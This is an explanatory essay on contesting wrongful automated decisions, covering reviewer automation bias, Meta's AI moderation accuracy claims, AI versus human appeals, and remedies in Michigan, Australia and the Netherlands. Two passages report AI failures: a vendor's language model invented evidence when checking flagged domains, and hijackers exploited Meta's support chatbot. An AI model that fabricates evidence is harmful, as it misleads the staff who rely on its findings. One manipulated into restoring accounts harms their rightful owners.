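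Reviewers also get used to a system that is usually right. If 95% of flags are correct, someone who approves them all is right 95% of the time but misses every mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It found that giving them useful help was difficult.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is a good counterexample. Staff there use a risk score when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and an evaluation cited by Green found that they overrode many of the score's errors. The staff also had the caller's report, so they could check the score against other information.

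### Accepting the answers that fit

Reviewers may also accept outputs that match their beliefs about a group and question those that don't. Researchers in the Netherlands tested this by showing people predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teachers. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

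In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefit scandal and did not find the same pattern. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, or they may have recognized what the test was about. Either way, the result doesn't show how they would treat real claimants several years later.

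There is also evidence of unequal treatment outside the laboratory. According to Green, American judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Human review can therefore make an even-handed system discriminatory. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people from each of two groups, and reviewers clear 60 in the first group but only 30 in the second. Then 40 innocent people in the first group and 70 in the second are still flagged.

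### Do warnings and explanations help?

Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes seems to improve their checking more than reminding them of their duty. In an experiment with an AI-based dashboard, people who were told about system errors checked its output more thoroughly. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect.

Explanations of how the software reached its result are less reliable. Green cites studies in which such explanations made people trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nevertheless recommends showing reviewers what drove an output and how confident the system was. These details can tell reviewers where to look, but a label such as "unusual login pattern" may also make a false alarm more convincing. Reviewers can check that label only if they also get the login records.

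A new tool's effect on decisions can also fade. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their old habits. An agency that tests its reviewers only in the first month may therefore learn little about how they behave a year later.

### The case for letting AI handle appeals

The strongest argument for AI review is the number of cases. Spending five minutes on each of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users have contested would take about 8,000 full-time employees a year. A platform that won't pay for that can have people review a few cases carefully or rush through all of them.

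An AI system can read an account's whole history in seconds, at any hour. Meta (2026) says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. The newer systems also spare staff from looking at graphic images all day. In an early test, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

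In another of Meta's examples, its AI stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A human reviewer might have considered each of these harmless. Running the same check before deciding an appeal could clear the florist.

AI review also costs little enough to use on every ban, including those nobody appeals. This would help people who can't find the appeal form or have given up.

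*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes how models can also help human reviewers by summarizing evidence and writing explanations based on the platform's rules. The reviewer would still decide, but could spend those 96 seconds weighing the evidence instead of searching for it.

The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board accept much of this case. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that the new models could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations. They add that AI still has difficulty with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and they urge Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

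### What Meta's 13% figure leaves open

In July 2026 a Meta spokesman said the company's new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, according to The Next Web. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the figures come from tests of how well the models enforce content policies. They therefore don't directly measure how accurately the tools ban accounts or decide appeals.

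The claim also depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose staff review 100,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. They catch 8,000 of the violations and wrongly remove 800 harmless posts. The new tools would catch 8,800 violations, or 10% more. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, these fall by 13%. If it also includes missed violations, which fall from 2,000 to 1,200, total mistakes can fall by 13% even if wrongful removals rise by more than half.

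| | Staff | New tools, counting only wrongful removals | New tools, counting missed violations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 8,000 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Violations missed | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Harmless posts removed | 800 | 696 | 1,236 |
| Mistakes as defined | 800 or 2,800 | 696 | 2,436 |

When Meta announced the change in March, it promised fewer "over-enforcement mistakes", which suggests the more favorable meaning. Even with that meaning, the improvement would be modest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. If one removal in ten is wrong, a 13% reduction would lower the number of wrongful removals from 100 to 87 per thousand.

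To assess the claim, an outsider would need to know how many posts staff and AI each wrongly removed, and how many violations each missed, on the same random sample. They would also need separate results for each rule and language, because a good average could hide a rise in false accusations of child exploitation. Reliably detecting a drop in the share of wrongful removals from 10% to 8.7% would take about 8,000 removals by staff and 8,000 by AI. That is a small sample for a company of Meta's size, so it could easily publish more detailed results.

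The outsider would also need to know who decided which answers were correct. Meta said in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content its platforms contain. If a similar model graded the moderation tests, an error that both models made would count as a correct answer. Independent human graders would make the figure more convincing.

Meta also replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools. But the 13% figure compares the new tools with staff, not with the older software, and Meta didn't explain in its reply why the appeals failed. Meta could run the new tools on accounts that the old ones banned and have staff examine every case where the results differ.

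It is also unclear how many appeals people will decide. In March Meta said that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* contrasts this with users' reports of unexplained rejections. Meta's wording doesn't commit it to having a person read every appeal, and could also describe staff who only design the system or check a sample.

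The Decoder reports that Meta has given language models about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle, and planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. One insider said that the models still removed harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

### Why a second model can repeat the first one's mistake

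Suppose a model wrongly bans one in every 1,000 innocent users. Among 100 million innocent users, it bans 100,000. They all appeal to a second model with the same error rate. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the second model wrongly upholds about 100 bans. If it repeats half of the first model's errors, it upholds about 50,000.

In both cases, the second model would judge 99.9% of all innocent users correctly. That figure is little help in predicting how well it handles appeals, because the first model misjudged everyone who appeals a wrongful ban. An operator should instead test the second model on bans known to be mistaken, along with some justified ones, since a model that reversed every ban would get a perfect score on the mistaken ones.

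Models can make the same errors because they receive the same misleading data. Any number of them could correctly classify the florist's post as a scam but wrongly recommend keeping her banned.

AI models can also learn human reviewers' errors. Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. If those reviewers often mistook adults in swimwear for minors, a model may learn to make the same mistake. Meta reportedly told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A different model can catch mistakes that the first one missed, but less often if both learned from the same decisions.

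*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a debate between models in which one acts as prosecutor, another as defender and a third as judge. The review reports that such debates improve decisions about ambiguous content and reduce invented claims. They could help with a joke that one model misclassified as literal, but they wouldn't help the florist if the defender had no login records to cite.

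*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a model needs more than the written rules because moderation depends on context, timing and intention. An appeal that lets the user explain can supply some of this information, which the first model didn't have. But scammers can also use AI to write thousands of plausible explanations, whereas login records are harder to fake.

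The web security vendor described earlier had a second system search the web for new evidence that flagged domains were legitimate. It found thousands of real mistakes, but its language model also made up some of the evidence, so staff still had to check the sources.

An AI reviewer that can restore accounts is also a target for hijackers, who have already exploited Meta's support chatbot. A platform could reduce this risk by letting the AI restore access only on a device the owner had used before the suspicious login, and sending other cases to staff. Owners who had lost their only device would then wait longer to recover their accounts.

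### Which reviewer for which mistake

| Cause of the wrongful exclusion | What would reveal it | AI review | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software mistakes a chessboard for a banned image | The picture itself | Helps if the second model works differently from the first | Helps even with little time |
| A hacker posted the scam | Login and device records | Fast and cheap if it gets the records | Helps if the reviewer has the records and enough time |
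| Software takes a joke or local slang literally | The context and the user's explanation | Uneven, though a debate between models may help | Helps if the reviewer knows the language and the community |
| A rule invents income by averaging wages | Weekly wage records from outside the file | Repeats the error if it applies the rule | Repeats the error unless the reviewer may question the rule |

A platform could combine human and AI review by letting AI quickly lift bans when new records clearly show the user was wrongly banned, and having a person review the appeals the AI would reject. That would focus staff time on users who still stand to lose their accounts. It would also put staff under pressure to agree with the AI, so the platform could hide the AI's conclusion until the reviewer had recorded a first opinion.

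Neither a human reviewer nor a second AI system helps much with the errors in the last row if both have to follow the same rule as the software. Michigan's investigators, like the software, had to treat a failure to respond as fraud, and the agency later reversed 44% of the findings in the cases referred to those investigators.

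## Can individual appeals fix a faulty system, or must the system be corrected as a whole?

In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 accusations of unemployment fraud, while the agency's review reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed. By that measure, correcting the system as a whole did far more good. But the review began only after judges had rejected most of the accusations that reached them. Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on each approach. The lawsuits and compensation schemes of the past decade offer some evidence.

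### Citron's plan to repair the hearing

Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers make policy without meaning to. They change a rule slightly when they translate it into code, and the altered rule then decides thousands of cases. For example, Colorado's benefits software illegally applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. It also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

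A hearing may not expose such a fault, because hearing officers tend to trust computers and Colorado's software kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron therefore wanted agencies to teach hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail which of the computer's findings they had relied on.

Citron also argued that when courts weigh costs to decide what procedure a person is due, they should count the benefit to everyone the correction would help. Suppose software ends a child's health coverage, and an expert would charge $40,000 to find out why. That looks far too expensive for one child, but if the same fault has cut off 2,000 children, the expert costs $20 per child.

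The rest of her plan concerns the system itself. Vendors would publish their source code, except where public safety outweighs openness, as it might for the No Fly List. Agencies would test the software on invented cases and set up boards where the public could comment on the design. Published code would have revealed Michigan's rule for averaging wages, but it would reveal much less about a risk score, because nobody writes down the score's conditions.

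### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one official took the trouble to investigate. Huq argues that her case doesn't establish that everyone should have a right to human review, because correcting one error doesn't show how review affects the total number of errors.

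People the system rightly refused can also appeal, and reviewers will believe some of them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that their children deserved. If they persuade the reviewers, their appeals add errors. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

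How much this matters depends on how good the system is. Suppose half of the wrongly refused people appeal, as do a third of the rightly refused. Suppose also that reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals they see and mistakenly reverse 20% of the correct ones.

| | Fairly accurate system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| People refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 700 |
| Wrongful refusals reversed | 40 | 280 |
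| Correct refusals reversed by mistake | 60 | 20 |
| Errors after appeals | 120 | 440 |

Appeals make the first system slightly worse and the second much better, so Huq's objection has little force against a system like Michigan's. Even there, appeals leave most errors in place. Huq's evidence also comes largely from predictions about who will commit another crime, which nobody can check at the time. A reviewer, by contrast, can often find out with a few phone calls whether a background check contains false information about Taylor.

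Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. The tool making the decision must have sound training data and respect privacy and equality. In a companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, he argues for enforcing such rights through a mix of regulation in advance and lawsuits on behalf of many people. He would also keep machines from making moral judgments. By that standard, Michigan should not have let software decide whether someone had meant to cheat.

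### Why others would keep the individual right

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. They base this right on due process, but would extend it to private companies. Appeals can correct errors, and they also respect the dignity of people who would otherwise have no say in a decision about their own lives. The second reason would apply even if appeals did not improve overall accuracy.

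The right could take several forms. Kaminski and Urban distinguish rights to a procedure from rights to a particular result. They also distinguish precise rules from general standards. A precise rule might give a company 30 days to answer a complaint, while a general standard might ask only for a fair process. The difference matters to a banned user because a company can meet a 30-day deadline with a form letter.

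Gilman also supports an individual right but thinks Kaminski and Urban are too optimistic about hearings. On average, 44.8% of Americans accused of food stamp fraud waive their right to a hearing, and in Colorado 67% do. A study of Colorado's hearings found that judges accepted very weak evidence of intent, such as a signature on a complicated 16-page application. In Michigan, managers at the unemployment agency complained about judges who criticized its system, and a senior official at the hearings office then pressured those judges.

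Gilman concludes that benefit claimants need both accurate systems and hearings to enforce their rights. She also wants agencies to treat a mismatch as a possible overpayment, and to call it fraud only after a person has examined the evidence and found that the claimant acted deliberately. This would have spared most of the people accused in Michigan a penalty of up to four times the debt, but it wouldn't have stopped the agency from billing people based on income that existed only because of averaging.

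### Errors that only one approach can find

People who appeal supply facts that nobody thought to include in a test. A housing agency could run thousands of invented applicants through a background check before launch and still not discover that a real record about Catherine Taylor was wrong.

Other errors can't be seen in any single file. Suppose an agency investigates 600 of 10,000 foreign-born claimants and 300 of 10,000 others, although both groups make mistakes equally often. If the agency had investigated foreign-born claimants at the same rate as the others, about 300 of the 600 investigations would not have happened, but nobody can say which 300. The group as a whole can prove that it was treated differently, but each person investigated can show only an even chance of having been singled out.

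*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that group lawsuits could provide a remedy in such cases. It gives the example of a moderation algorithm that discriminates against Black creators, where statistics might prove harm to the group but not to any particular member. Group lawsuits also make it worthwhile to pursue losses too small to justify each person hiring a lawyer.

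Automation can make these lawsuits easier or harder. When one program replaces hundreds of officials, the same fault may have harmed everyone affected. But if a company replaces a web page with a chatbot, customers may get different answers, and a court may decide that their claims have too little in common. The article suggests that lawmakers could help by making developers liable, since the developer's conduct is the same for everyone, or by penalizing the use of an unlawful tool without requiring proof of what it did to each person.

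People accused by the same software can't always sue as a group. In *Cahoo*, the federal lawsuit over Michigan's MiDAS system, the judge refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone the system had accused, because the alleged violations differed too much from person to person. Some people's notices had gone to online accounts they no longer used, while other people's letters had gone to the wrong address. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several variations of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right might avoid this problem if the group could challenge the software itself.

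### What collective remedies achieved in Michigan

Gilman describes five collective remedies or lawsuits that followed accusations by Michigan's unemployment agency.

| Remedy | Who benefited | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Some of the people wrongly accused through MiDAS | $20.8 million in 2017 | Two to four years after the accusations |
| *Zynda* | Future claimants | A promise in 2017 to have a person review every fraud allegation | About two years |
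| *Cahoo* | A handful of plaintiffs | $180,000 from two vendors in 2024 | About seven years |
| *Bauserman* | People wrongly accused of fraud | $20 million in 2024 | More than eight years |
| *Saunders* | People who had to repay benefits before their appeals were decided | $55 million, approved in 2025 | About three years |

The refunds reached people faster than compensation from *Bauserman* did, and they didn't depend on anyone winning a lawsuit. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. But the refunds returned only what the state had taken, and couldn't undo a bankruptcy or bring back a home that someone had lost in the meantime.

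Collective remedies also failed to prevent new problems. In 2017 Michigan passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings. The law addressed the most notorious fault, but not the practice of collecting money while an appeal was pending, as the agency had done with Grant Bauserman's tax refund. *Saunders* concerned much the same practice, applied to pandemic benefits.

The promise in *Zynda* has been hard to enforce as well. People have gone back to court, alleging that the state broke the agreement and still improperly freezes benefits and demands repayment. Gilman reported in spring 2026 that this litigation was continuing. Individual appeals are one of the few ways for outsiders to find out whether an agency has made the changes a settlement requires.

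### Compensation that needs appeals of its own

The Dutch government promised up to €30,000 to each victim of the childcare benefit affair, but the payments were delayed. A standard sum should be quick to pay because officials don't have to calculate each family's loss, but they still have to decide which of the nearly 70,000 applicants were victims.

The compensation office at first turned away thousands of parents whom it later recognized as victims, and it may also have paid many people who weren't victims. So even a scheme designed to correct mass errors needed to recheck individual cases.

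Both problems come from trying to reconstruct old decisions from poor records. Demanding proof excludes parents who lost their papers years ago or never got an explanation from the tax authority, while accepting their word means the office will pay some people who were treated properly. A benefits agency could avoid much of this by recording, whenever it stops a payment, its reason and whether it wrote to the person first.

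### Could negligence law force agencies to take care?

Australians who sued together over Robodebt argued that the government had been negligent. The case settled, so no court decided whether they were right. Qian (2025), in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, wants courts to recognize that governments owe benefit recipients a duty of care when they use algorithms to look for fraud.

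One obstacle is that courts are reluctant to second-guess government policy. Qian responds by separating the policy from the way officials carry it out. She relies on *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, a British case from 1970 about boys in an institution for young offenders. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated the decision to run an open institution as policy, but held that staff had to take reasonable care in supervising the boys. Qian uses a second English case from the 1970s to argue that designing a system is also part of carrying out a policy.

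If an Australian court accepted this distinction, it would treat the decision to recover overpaid benefits as policy and leave it alone. It would treat spreading a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights as a design choice, and could ask whether a careful agency would have made it. An agency that might have to pay damages for a careless design would have a reason to test the design before using it.

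Qian acknowledges that some recent court decisions don't support the distinction between policy and operation. A negligence claim also comes after the harm, and each person would probably have to prove their own loss. A claim might make sense for someone who lost a house over a false debt, but few people would sue alone over a few hundred dollars.

### Testing before launch

A good test uses cases with known answers. Michigan could have used the case of the woman in the earlier example, who worked for part of a quarter and truthfully reported no earnings for the rest. If the software had accused her of hiding income, the agency would have known something was wrong before it sent any letters. Citron wants independent policy experts to write such cases and agencies to run them before launch and again whenever the rules change.

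Agencies can't rely on vendors to test their systems unprompted. Citron found that contractors had not adequately tested benefits systems in Colorado and Texas, and pointed out that a company trying to bid lowest has little reason to budget for testing. She suggested that contracts let a state accept software only after it passes testing.

Tests with invented cases miss problems that come from real data and real people. They wouldn't have shown that many people accused by MiDAS had stopped checking their online accounts. A trial on a few hundred real cases, with staff contacting each person before the agency took any action, would have been more likely to reveal this.

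### Publishing errors and canceling contracts

Gilman wants agencies and vendors to report how many people they accuse using these systems, why, how many appeal, and how many accusations prove false. The reports would break down results by characteristics such as race, age and disability. Vendors would also pay a penalty for baseless accusations. If the penalty depended on successful appeals, a vendor would save money whenever wrongly accused people failed to appeal. Basing it on a random audit would avoid that problem.

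She also recommends contracts that let an agency cancel a system that misses clear targets. Indiana shows why these terms matter. In 2006 the state hired a group of companies led by IBM to run its benefits applications under a $1.34 billion contract. The contractor lost documents and wrongly refused people. An 80-year-old woman lost her health coverage because she missed a required call to a hotline while she was in the hospital with heart failure.

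Indiana ended the contract in 2009, and the courts eventually awarded the state $78 million in damages. The claimants couldn't sue for breach because the contract denied them any right to enforce it. Canceling a bad system protects future applicants, but people it has already harmed need a separate remedy.

### When to stop a system

An agency could also commit in advance to pausing a system if too many appeals against its decisions succeed. Michigan's system would have met this test, since judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them. But tens of thousands of cases were waiting for a hearing, so this evidence came late, and an agency could delay it further by letting the queue grow.

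Random checks would reveal a faulty system faster and more reliably than appeals. Suppose an agency promises that at most 10% of its fraud findings are wrong. Each month, investigators thoroughly recheck 100 randomly chosen findings, and the agency pauses the system if 20 or more are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, the agency would pause the system in only about one month in 500, but if it were 30%, the agency would almost certainly pause it in the first month.

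Michigan made about 68,000 fraud findings in the MiDAS period, or roughly 3,000 a month, and later reversed most of them. A pause after the first month could have spared tens of thousands of people, but only if investigators had contacted people and looked for new facts. If they had treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, as the software did, they would have approved many of the same mistakes.

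An agency could pause the automatic findings and penalties but still look for fraud by continuing to send the software's flags to investigators.

### Reopening similar cases without an appeal

A successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects many other people, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out. But those people benefit only if someone looks for them, and the Australian government didn't do that after the tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

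An agency could reopen similar cases in four steps.

1. The software records which rule and which data led to each decision.
2. When an appeal shows that a rule is wrong, staff search for every case decided under it.
3. The agency stops collecting money in those cases while it checks them.
4. It corrects the cases it can from its own records, and contacts people only when it needs more information.

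The first step, keeping a record, has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Without one, Colorado's agency would have struggled to find everyone affected by a faulty rule. The fourth step is harder when someone else holds the correct information, as when Michigan struggled to get weekly wage figures from employers. Withdrawing an accusation when such figures are missing may let a few guilty people off, but it makes the agency that made the accusation bear the consequences of missing evidence.

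### Fraud and the cost of waiting

Pausing a system or paying people during an appeal can be expensive. Gilman wants agencies to stop presuming fraud, but accepts that criminals stole an estimated $100 billion or more from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic and that agencies need to fight such crime.

If a criminal group used stolen identities to file 1,000 claims worth $400 a week each, a state that had to keep paying through a ten-week appeal would lose $4 million and probably never get it back. A rule that payments always continue during an appeal would therefore reward organized fraud. The state could limit the loss by requiring people to confirm their identity first, then paying those who do while it settles the remaining questions.

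Waiting to collect an old debt is much less risky. In cases like *Saunders*, the state had already paid the benefits, and the question was whether to take the money back before or after the appeal. The state may lose some interest by waiting, and a few people may spend the money or disappear. But collecting before the appeal may leave people who owe nothing without money for rent. Even a state that is very worried about fraud could accept the risk of letting appeals finish before it garnishes wages.

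Fraud checks can cause harmful delays. In 2025 officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asserted that 40% of claims made to the Social Security Administration by phone were fraudulent. The agency introduced automated checks that delayed claims by three days. Among 110,000 claims, it found two that were very likely to be fraudulent. The checks may also have deterred some thieves, a benefit this count doesn't include. But the agency ended the delay and kept the checks, so it evidently thought it could look for fraud without making everyone wait.
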